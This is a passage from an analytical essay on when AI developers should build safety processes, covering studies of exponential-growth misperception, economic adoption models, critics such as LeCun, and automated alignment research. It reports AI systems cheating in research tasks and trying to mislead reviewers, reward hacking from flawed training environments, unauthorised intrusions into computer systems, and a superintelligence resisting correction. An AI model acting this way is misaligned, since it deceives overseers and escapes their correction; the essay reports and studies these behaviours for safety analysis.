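People are poor at foreseeing exponential growth, which is part of why an early start needs arguing for. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend rising series of numbers, such as an index of air pollution. One such series, also used in Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and the best prediction for five years later is 22,026.

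The usual guess is far lower. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised earlier results in a simple model in which people continue the series by multiplying, but by much too small a factor. If the true series grows as e^(bx), they extend it roughly as if the exponent were βbx, with β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, someone with a β of 0.2 would expect growth of 22 per cent a year instead of the true 172 per cent, and would predict about 400 instead of 22,026. Showing people more of the series did not help. The error was considerably smaller for decreasing series, perhaps because people find very small predictions easier to believe than very large ones.

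*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested whether the same mistake affected opinions about a real emergency. It reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. They put the early figures too high and the later ones too low, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent.

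In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that people often forget how the virus speeds up and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely than the other participants' did. In the third, everyone was told the current number of infections and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days later, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Some participants had to write down four intermediate estimates first, and their final forecasts were 173 per cent higher than those of people who answered straight away. In both studies, the people who received help were also more supportive of social distancing. These differences were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

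The way researchers state the trend matters too. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told some participants that an infection was growing by 26 per cent a day and others that it doubled every three days, which is nearly the same. The true number of cases at the end of the period was close to a million, but the median guess was 15,000 in the growth-rate group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group. People did even worse when asked how many cases a slower growth rate would prevent. The correct answer was over 980,000, and the median guesses were 8,600 and 82,000 respectively. Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83 and 91 per cent of those asked expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but participants still made the same mistake.

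None of these experiments was about AI. The researchers already knew the trend and could check the answers against it, whereas people disagree about whether AI capabilities will keep growing exponentially. Even someone who had fully overcome the bias could have badly overestimated the spread of the virus. The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March 2020. If these had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population in less than five weeks, but growth slowed long before then.

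The participants were also members of the public making quick estimates. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work that found the bias even among people with more mathematical skill and people paid to be accurate. But AI developers plan with charts and doubling times, which should help them avoid it, so the finding may apply better to the directors, legislators and customers they have to persuade. Joseph thought that sceptics inside the field had made a similar error. He said that each time developers put more computation into their models, many people expected it to be the last increase that would help, and they were frequently wrong. But he was running a team whose work depended on further increases, and he didn't give a count of the predictions.

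The experiments are a good reason to calculate how much time is left instead of trusting a feeling that there is plenty. The calculation still requires a growth rate and some evidence that the rate will continue.

### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found conditions under which a technology that improves quickly should be adopted slowly, contrary to the usual economic advice. In their model, every sector of the economy begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may prove disastrous at an unknown date. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back and will keep suffering the damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one, so waiting provides information.

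Where the new technology suits every sector as well as the old one did, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − h) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g and h are their growth rates. μ is the current belief that a disaster will happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive. η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The damage is δ times what the new technology produces, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

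The left side of the inequality is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the expected loss if a disaster traps the sector, including all the output and damage that would follow. When the damage is greater than the output, so that δ is above 1, a higher g makes the last term larger. In the paper's numerical example, ρ is 4 per cent. Raising g from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent reduces ρ − g from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, which makes the same initial damage count seven times as much. A short delay also matters less, because so much of the benefit from a fast-growing technology lies in the distant future.

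The example starts with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to give it up, and the damage would be one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should ideally come after about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Faster growth means that the more dangerous sectors should wait longer. By the same equations, the least dangerous sectors should switch earlier, after about nine years at the higher rate compared with 18 at the lower, because the gains build up sooner.

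The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a disaster would do less damage than the value of what the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is neutral about risk and that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. This leaves out the learning by doing that Anthropic's co-founders rely on. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if early use teaches people about misuse, experimenting in a few sectors might be worthwhile. The growth rates are those of economic output, a few per cent a year, and the model stops working if g reaches ρ, so nobody can simply insert an AI capability that doubles every few months. They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret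 it with caution.

The model doesn't include a safety process either. Society chooses only when to adopt, so the most direct lesson is about adopting dangerous technology more slowly. But the paper also notes that faster adoption can be better if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. For example, a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing an AI system might lower η, the chance that adoption can't be reversed. Halving η from 0.5 to 0.25 in the paper's equations brings full adoption forward by roughly ten years at either growth rate. On this view, early safety work lets people use a beneficial technology sooner, which gives even an impatient company a reason to pay for it.

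### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished preparation that loses its value quickly from preparation that gains value the longer it has been in place. He was writing about dangers that could destroy humanity's future. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years on a particular safety technique may find that it addressed the wrong problem, or that somebody else would have solved the problem anyway.

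Anthropic had a similar reason for not defining its ASL-4 tests in advance. Joseph recalled that people had once expected a computer that mastered chess to be as intelligent as a human. He thought choosing the right tests was very hard, and that the company would do it better as models got closer to having the relevant abilities.

Several kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Correcting a project's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. Training people or making an organisation more efficient brings benefits for longer. Work that attracts more workers can compound, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some tasks also have to be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start.

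Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time of writing had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. These were rough judgements, and a ratio of early to late value is not quite the same as f, but they fit the earlier example fairly well, where the company should wait at f = 0.1. They suggest that a company should apply the inequality to each piece of work separately. A specific list of questions for testing a model's knowledge of viruses may be out of date within a year. The specialists who can write a new list, and an agreed rule about who can stop a launch, will probably still be useful whatever the next danger is.

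Money can't always make up for lost time, because some work compounds and some has to be done in sequence. If every experienced member of a testing team can train one newcomer a year, a team of five can grow to 40 in three years, but a company that starts with five people only a year before the danger arrives will have ten. Joseph gave a related example from his own research on training models. Complicated projects could take months and were hard to speed up by working in parallel, because people had to understand the result of one experiment before designing the next.

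The balance has changed since 2014. Ord had 25 to 35 years in mind, based on a survey in which experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers. A developer that expects a dangerous ability within a year or two can see it much more clearly, so it has less reason to postpone specific tests and safeguards. It also has less time for training and recruitment to compound. Ord was least sure about work that must happen in sequence, but the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, so for a danger two years away, that work would have to begin now.

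Ord's later essay, *Broad Timelines*, deals with not knowing which of these situations one is in. He argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people can plan sensibly without waiting to find out. He recommends considering the whole portfolio of work. For a developer, this would mean having some protections that work soon and some slower projects that help only if the danger comes later.

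### Preparing for anything

The inequality can seem to justify too much. Someone could use it to demand a safety process for every imaginable AI disaster, because almost any disaster has some chance of happening and a large enough loss makes up for a tiny chance. If p is one in a million and L is 100 million times C, building early is worthwhile as long as f is above 1 per cent.

Part of the answer is that the values of f and p must be justified. To build a safety process, someone has to decide what to test for, what result would be alarming, who will act on it and what they will do. If nobody can describe a danger in enough detail to make those decisions, very little of the early work is likely to fit, and f may be thousands of times smaller than it is for a danger with a known mechanism. Support for p can come from a measured trend in a related ability, which is evidence that a danger is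 approaching. Most imaginary disasters have no such trend.

Preparing for one danger also takes people away from others. Anthropic's co-founders thought their policy was useful partly because it named particular dangers and stopped employees worrying about "every last little thing". One of them said that a building whose fire alarm goes off every week is very unsafe, because nobody will react to a real fire. False alarms therefore belong in C, along with salaries. Since staff are limited, a company can't carry out every project that passes the test, so it has to compare projects by expected saving per unit of cost. A process that saves 1.5 for each unit spent should still wait if the same people could save 5 per unit elsewhere.

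These answers work for large losses but not for infinite ones. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any danger that might lead to it takes top priority, however small p and f are, and they can't use the inequality to rank two such dangers. They have to add a rule based on their own judgement, either limiting L or refusing to act on probabilities for which they have no evidence.

With a limit in place, the argument supports building specific safeguards for a fairly short list of dangers that people can describe and measure. For other dangers, it supports a modest amount of general preparation, such as training investigators and practising how to withdraw a model, because its value doesn't depend much on predicting the right danger.

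## The case for waiting until the danger is clearer

Supporters of waiting think people usually describe future dangers wrongly, so a developer should spend on protection in proportion to what its systems can demonstrably do. A developer following this advice would still test its models and fix the faults it found, but it would not build safeguards against abilities that no model had displayed.

### Designing for systems that do not exist

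The best-known statement of this view comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to lead AI research at Meta. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote about the need to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that this would first require at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

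Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reproduces the comparison he drew. It was as if someone in 1925 had urgently wanted to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at close to the speed of sound. Engineers could hardly have made such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet. They did it later, through decades of careful work and without any special recipe for safety. (LeCun added that no aircraft had yet crossed the Atlantic non-stop. Alcock and Brown had done it in 1919, but his argument doesn't depend on this.)

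NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* reports LeCun telling the BBC that AI would undoubtedly overtake human intelligence, but that researchers still lacked some essential concepts and would need years, if not decades, to find them. His argument is about when safety work can be done. Many of a jet's safety features respond to particular ways that jets fail. For example, an engine casing has to contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed, and nobody could have designed one in 1925. In the cost inequality, f, the share of early work that still fits the danger, would have been close to zero for jet safety work done then.

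Anthropic accepted much of this from the start. Its higher safety levels referred to systems that nobody had built, whereas even the strictest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that definitions of all the future levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", and it expected even its own sketch of them to change greatly. It therefore promised to define Level 4 before it first trained a Level 3 model, and to continue one level at a time.

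Aviation also shows that safety processes can be in place before a new technology arrives. The United States began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes under a 1926 law, 13 years before the first jet flew. Britain had employed accident investigators since the First World War. When two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in early 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure inside until the metal failed from fatigue. So the history supports LeCun on the design of safeguards but not on safety processes.

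Learning from accidents is riskier with AI than it was with aircraft. Aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes that killed a few dozen people at a time, and airlines could ground the aircraft afterwards. AI developers' safety frameworks cover events that might kill thousands, and nobody can take a stolen model out of use.

LeCun's argument depends on present models being weak. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a forum post about his views, he agrees with many safety researchers that the current kind of language model is uncontrollable, but thinks these models aren't powerful enough to be a threat. If he is wrong about their power, his view that they are uncontrollable is a reason to start safety work sooner. By June 2026, Amodei had cited Claude Mythos Preview, one of his own company's models, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as showing that frontier models pose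 very real risks in computer security, which would mean LeCun was wrong about that field.

In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), published that May, LeCun still thought fears of human extinction were wrong. He called them "extremely destructive" and said they had left some high-school students depressed. He may be right about extinction, but developers would still need a process for dealing with attacks on computer networks.

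### Laws written too soon

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, it is much harder for a city to reduce the number of cars once it has built its suburbs around them. Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and so to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

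Amodei used the dilemma to explain why Anthropic concluded in 2023 and 2024 that governments should go no further than transparency laws. The company already thought that AI might help someone make biological weapons, or endanger humanity through its own misbehaviour, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers. For this reason, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024.

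Under a transparency law, developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators can then use that evidence to write more precise rules. Anthropic later helped to pass such laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026.

This was a policy of waiting, with a plan to collect evidence in the meantime. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He asked for binding rules modelled on aviation, with compulsory independent testing for four kinds of danger and a government power to block a model's release. But he also worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, and noted that Congress can take several years to act. Waiting may well have improved the content of the law he wanted while making it late. He still recommended waiting on the next step. If AI comes to resemble nuclear material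 more than aircraft, he expects governments to need harsher measures, but he would only lay the foundations for them now.

His reasoning applies to companies too, up to a point. Amodei said that Anthropic had run into the same problem several times with its own policy. He wrote that when a company sets itself rigid requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be covered. He gave no data for the figure, which is probably illustrative. He added that companies can revise a voluntary policy much more easily than legislators can revise a law. Anthropic's policy, for example, has gone through nine versions in about three years.

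By Collingridge's test, a company has good reason to start earlier than a legislature. But the freedom to revise its own rules also lets a company loosen one that has become inconvenient, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so for convenience or because it had learned something. Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before the company had to meet it, and either reason could explain the change. A law, even one written late, can't be rewritten by the company in the week of a launch.

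### The price of false alarms

People who warn too early may find that nobody listens later. Anthropic's co-founders compared constant safety scares to a fire alarm that goes off every week, and thought their own company ran this risk. In their recorded conversation, one said that they had often seen where the technology was heading and felt a need to be careful, but had to be "even more careful not to be crying wolf" by declaring that innovation must stop. Another liked the policy because it postpones dramatic action until there is evidence to support it.

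Waiting also makes it easier to reach agreement. The co-founder responsible for buying computing power told Anthropic's other founders how useful the policy was with outsiders who expected slow progress. Both sides could accept that extreme measures would wait until AI became much more powerful, even if they disagreed about when. Nick Joseph, who had also promised restraint on costly measures, told 80,000 Hours that precautions tied to a test result win more support than a general appeal for caution.

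The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it released only a small version, for fear that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Several of Anthropic's future founders were involved, and one remembered using the model to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it might have huge policy implications. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of about the same size.

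Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt from the beginning, and sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a developer calls a new model dangerous. OpenAI overestimated the near-term harm. But its caution did little direct harm, delaying one model by nine months while OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse it. Nobody has measured how much attention later warnings lost as a result. People ridiculed OpenAI for publicly refusing to release the model. A team that quietly tests each new model raises no alarm, so the episode is a much stronger argument against announcing dangers and imposing safeguards early than against preparing for them.

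Waiting for a demonstrated ability also has a practical problem. One of the co-founders observed that it is easy to set a lower bound on what a model can do and hard to set an upper one. A single success proves that the model has an ability, but even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to elicit it. A developer that waits for proof will therefore already have the dangerous model when the proof arrives. Joseph said it would be "really scary" if the gap between a warning test and the real danger were as short as a week of training.

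### Slow adoption and resilience

The most developed case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they rearranged their factories around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If they are right, AI's effects on the world won't jump whenever its test scores do, and society will have time to see problems coming.

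They also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no good set of past cases and no established theory to calculate it from. This is a basic objection to the cost inequality, which requires a value for p. Instead of prediction, they recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. They would put many defences outside the model. For instance, a model asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether it is helping with a fraud, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

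Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a guide to the essay that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. That November, they published a list of points on which they agreed with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both sides accepted that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and both supported transparency and auditing.

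Slow adoption protects well against harms that depend on wide use, such as mass unemployment. It protects much less against a single person with a dangerous purpose, who doesn't have to reorganise a hospital or a factory before using AI. Adoption has also been fast inside the AI companies. Amodei wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major developers. Mistakes at these companies could affect the next generation of models before most other businesses have adopted the current one.

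Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which work only if they exist before the trouble starts. Their disagreement with people who want to build safety processes early is therefore more about what to prepare for and who should do it than about when to prepare.

### Who gains from the warnings

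Some critics think developers talk about exponential growth because it is good for business. In 2023 LeCun accused supporters of AI regulation of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", Gizmodo reported. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules written to its own advantage. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he feared early rules would help the largest companies and stifle their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

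Compulsory safety rules can favour large companies, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A testing programme that costs 10 million dollars a year takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion, and 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns 50 million. Warnings that a product will soon be dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising to investors, since they imply that the product will be powerful.

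Amodei replied to Sacks within days. He said that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that California's SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His 2026 proposals would also apply only to models above a certain computing threshold, and would let a government block releases, including Anthropic's. He wrote that people worry because the risks are real, and rejected the common industry view that AI merely needs better marketing.

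The exemptions largely answer the worry about small companies, but they don't help a challenger just large enough to train a frontier model. Anthropic also said it would put substantial money behind its proposals, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who already suspects its motives. Its founders have been open about the commercial side of safety. One said that customers choose Claude because they think it is safer, and the founders hope competitors will copy whatever makes Anthropic successful, including its safety work.

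None of this shows whether AI is improving as fast as the company claims. The critics had their own interests, since Meta was giving away its Llama models when LeCun spoke and Sacks came to government from venture capital. The charge is a good reason for outsiders to check developers' forecasts and test results, particularly when a developer uses them to argue for a law. It is a weaker objection to a safety process inside the company, because the company bears most of the burden.

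### Leaving the work to later AI

If AI keeps getting better at research, safety research should get cheaper. Suppose a piece of work costs 1,000 dollars today and its price halves every six months. In two years it will cost about 60 dollars, so a developer that does not need the work sooner should wait. Exponential growth, which is used to argue for starting early, is therefore also a reason to delay.

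Some evidence supports the premise. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed in August with *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which tested automated research on ten kinds of alignment failure, where AI systems don't behave as people intend. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

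For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model and gave five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to improve the model's behaviour. Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each copy then proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and all five copies could see what the others had tried. Chen and colleagues banned copying a stronger model's answers and training on test questions, and they rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

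They measured success on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five tests, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests scores 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57 per cent. A method that makes no progress on any one of the tests scores zero overall.

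Anthropic reported that the automated researchers closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. On a test they had never seen, the leading method also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in difficult simulated conversations.

The comparison with people needs more care. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. These researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people each had one attempt and saw no results, while the automated researchers' score is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well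 by luck.

For deception, Anthropic's summary has the automated researchers closing 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, but this compares the machines' winning methods with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was 20 per cent better than the best human one, which implies that the best human method closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

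The difference in cost is easier to accept. An automated researcher costs about 4 dollars an hour in model fees, while the people earned 150 dollars an hour. Running five automated researchers for 48 hours each therefore costs about 960 dollars, compared with 1,200 dollars for one person's eight hours. The 960 dollars doesn't include the graphics processors or the agents that checked the work.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. A developer that meant to leave alignment to AI would need this arrangement, with each model correcting its successor. However, the final score probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because it came from the same kind of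 audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. The trial also covered only the ten chosen behaviours, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training.

The study has a bolder title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title fits the evidence better because someone had already described all ten behaviours and built tests for them, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

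### What automation leaves for people to do

The study depended heavily on earlier human work. People had built the tests, and more than one was needed because methods the AI developed against a single test did not carry over to others. People had also written the research the AI read. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used variations on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the score on that behaviour fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they ran this comparison only once. If developers had put off safety research until AI could do it, the AI would have had much less to work with.

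Falling costs may still not be enough. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines "safety tax" as the investment in safety that a technology needs at each level of power. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, the necessary tax rises. Cotton-Barratt suspects, without much confidence, that this will happen at first, because researchers have better measures of capability than of safety and automated research works best with a clear measure. Chen and colleagues share the worry. Their machines could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training, whereas some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Cotton-Barratt also points out that work on the risks of the first human-level systems can't wait for later AI, because those systems will already exist by then.

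Somebody also has to check the automated work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this work could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Training pressure tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. These mistakes may not look like human ones, and human reviewers may be unable to evaluate some of the arguments at all.

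Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, together they miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent if they always miss the same errors. In the August study, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating.

Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by automated researchers. In most of these cases, the automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues think their task is safer to automate than most because tests fixed in advance decide whether a method works. They also say their machines were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might manipulate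 the scoring.

For research without such tests, people have to judge the work themselves. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed a biased or mistaken idea of what had happened. AI can help reviewers, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith doubts that it would enable average online workers to assess new research in string theory. A company that relies on automated safety research will need reviewers who understand the subject.

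Hiring and training qualified reviewers takes about as long as it did before the research was automated. The same goes for giving someone the authority to stop a launch, and for showing colleagues, customers and governments that this person will use it. Anthropic launched a model with Level 3 safeguards 20 months after first committing to them. An automated researcher can produce a promising method in two days, but if the company has nobody qualified to reject it, the method may go into the next model unchecked.

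## The case that preparation is not enough without slowing down

People who want AI development to slow down agree with advocates of early preparation that reviewers, tests and safeguards take a long time to put in place, but they think exponential growth makes this problem worse than those advocates admit. They argue that if a company's safety work can't grow as fast as its models improve, starting early only postpones the day it falls behind, so the company must also slow model development, which developers call pacing.

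While developers build a safeguard, capabilities grow by a factor of

2^(B/d)

where B is the build time and d is the doubling time. Anthropic's Level 3 protections took 20 months from promise to launch. If capabilities doubled every six months, they would grow about tenfold in that time. Building twice as fast would reduce the growth to about threefold, and so would stretching the doubling time to a year. Companies can shorten build times only so far, so supporters of pacing want to lengthen the doubling time.

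Anthropic ran into a small version of this problem in spring 2026. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. A badly made environment can teach the model to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff were producing environments faster than its review system could vet them. The system was largely automatic, but a person had to decide each flagged case, and flaws began to pile up. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

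The company had been developing such tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, several models earlier, so it hadn't started late. But it caught up only when it stopped adding to the work. This is one company's account of one process, and a month was enough to catch up, so it hardly proves that all safety work will fall behind. But the delay arose where a person had to make a decision, which is the hardest part of a safety process to speed up.

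### A licence to continue

Soon after Anthropic published the first scaling policy, critics began to say that such policies allowed too much. In October 2023 Siméon Campos, of the French non-profit SaferAI, argued that they handled risk management backwards. In an industry such as nuclear power, regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by setting a maximum chance of a serious accident in a year. The operator then has to show that its plant stays below the limit. Anthropic had listed capabilities and matching safeguards without stating the chance of catastrophe that would remain with those safeguards in place. Campos therefore thought "responsible" was too strong a word for the policy, and suggested calling such documents voluntary safety commitments.

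A numerical limit on risk would face Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. People who want to wait for better evidence see this objection as a reason not to set a limit, while Campos's side holds that a developer that can't estimate the risk hasn't shown it to be acceptable and shouldn't proceed.

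The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of AI, goes much further and wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of AI far smarter than people. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that developers can't choose exactly what goals a model ends up with, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. Developers can correct a weak model that turns out badly, but a system much smarter than its makers could resist correction. The method for aligning it would therefore have to work the first time, on a system that nobody could have tested safely.

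If this is right, the practice that Anthropic's co-founders value highly has limited use. Four attempts at controlling weak models would not show whether the method works on a model strong enough to defeat it. MIRI's conclusion depends on two strong claims, that developers can learn little about stronger systems from weaker ones and that the first serious failure would be final. Both are open to doubt. In the summer of 2026, models at several companies attacked or entered computer systems without permission while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so developers could at least study those failures.

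### When safety makes the fall longer

Safety measures might even increase the eventual harm. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk. The bystander should refuse, because chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

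Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. (They suggest defining it as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

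It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors call this conclusion counterintuitive and offer it as a puzzle. Anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

A simple example shows how much the answer depends on growth. Suppose the damage a failure would do starts at 1 and doubles every six months, and the chance of a failure in each half-year is q. Over n half-years, the expected damage from the first failure is

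q × [(2(1 − q))ⁿ − 1] / (1 − 2q)

as long as q isn't exactly one half. The table gives the result for three years, alongside the expected damage from all failures if development carries on after each one.

| Chance of failure in each half-year | Expected damage from the first failure | Expected damage from all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 37.8 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 18.9 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Halving the chance of failure from 60 to 30 per cent more than doubles the expected damage from the first failure, as the argument predicts. Reducing it to 1 per cent brings the expected damage far below where it started, but only because the example ends after three years. If growth never stopped, any chance of failure q below one half would make the expected damage from the first failure grow without limit.

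Slowing growth therefore weakens the argument. If the damage doubled every year instead of every six months, the figure for a 30 per cent chance of failure would drop from 4.9 to 1.8 over the same three years. The danger would still eventually reach the same level, so a slowdown helps most if developers use the time to reduce q.

The last column suggests another objection, since safety measures always help when every failure counts. Cappelen and colleagues answer a version of it by arguing that if safety measures make one climb end worse, they will do the same for every later climb. That answer would work if the number of falls stayed the same, but safety measures also reduce the number of falls over a fixed period. Their argument is much stronger if the first failure is so bad that there won't be a second.

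They also doubt that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. All safety measures depend at some point on fallible people, and making them nearly perfect is much harder than causing damage. Hitting the innermost tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, but a powerful system can do great harm without being precise. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse in safety would do more damage the later it came.

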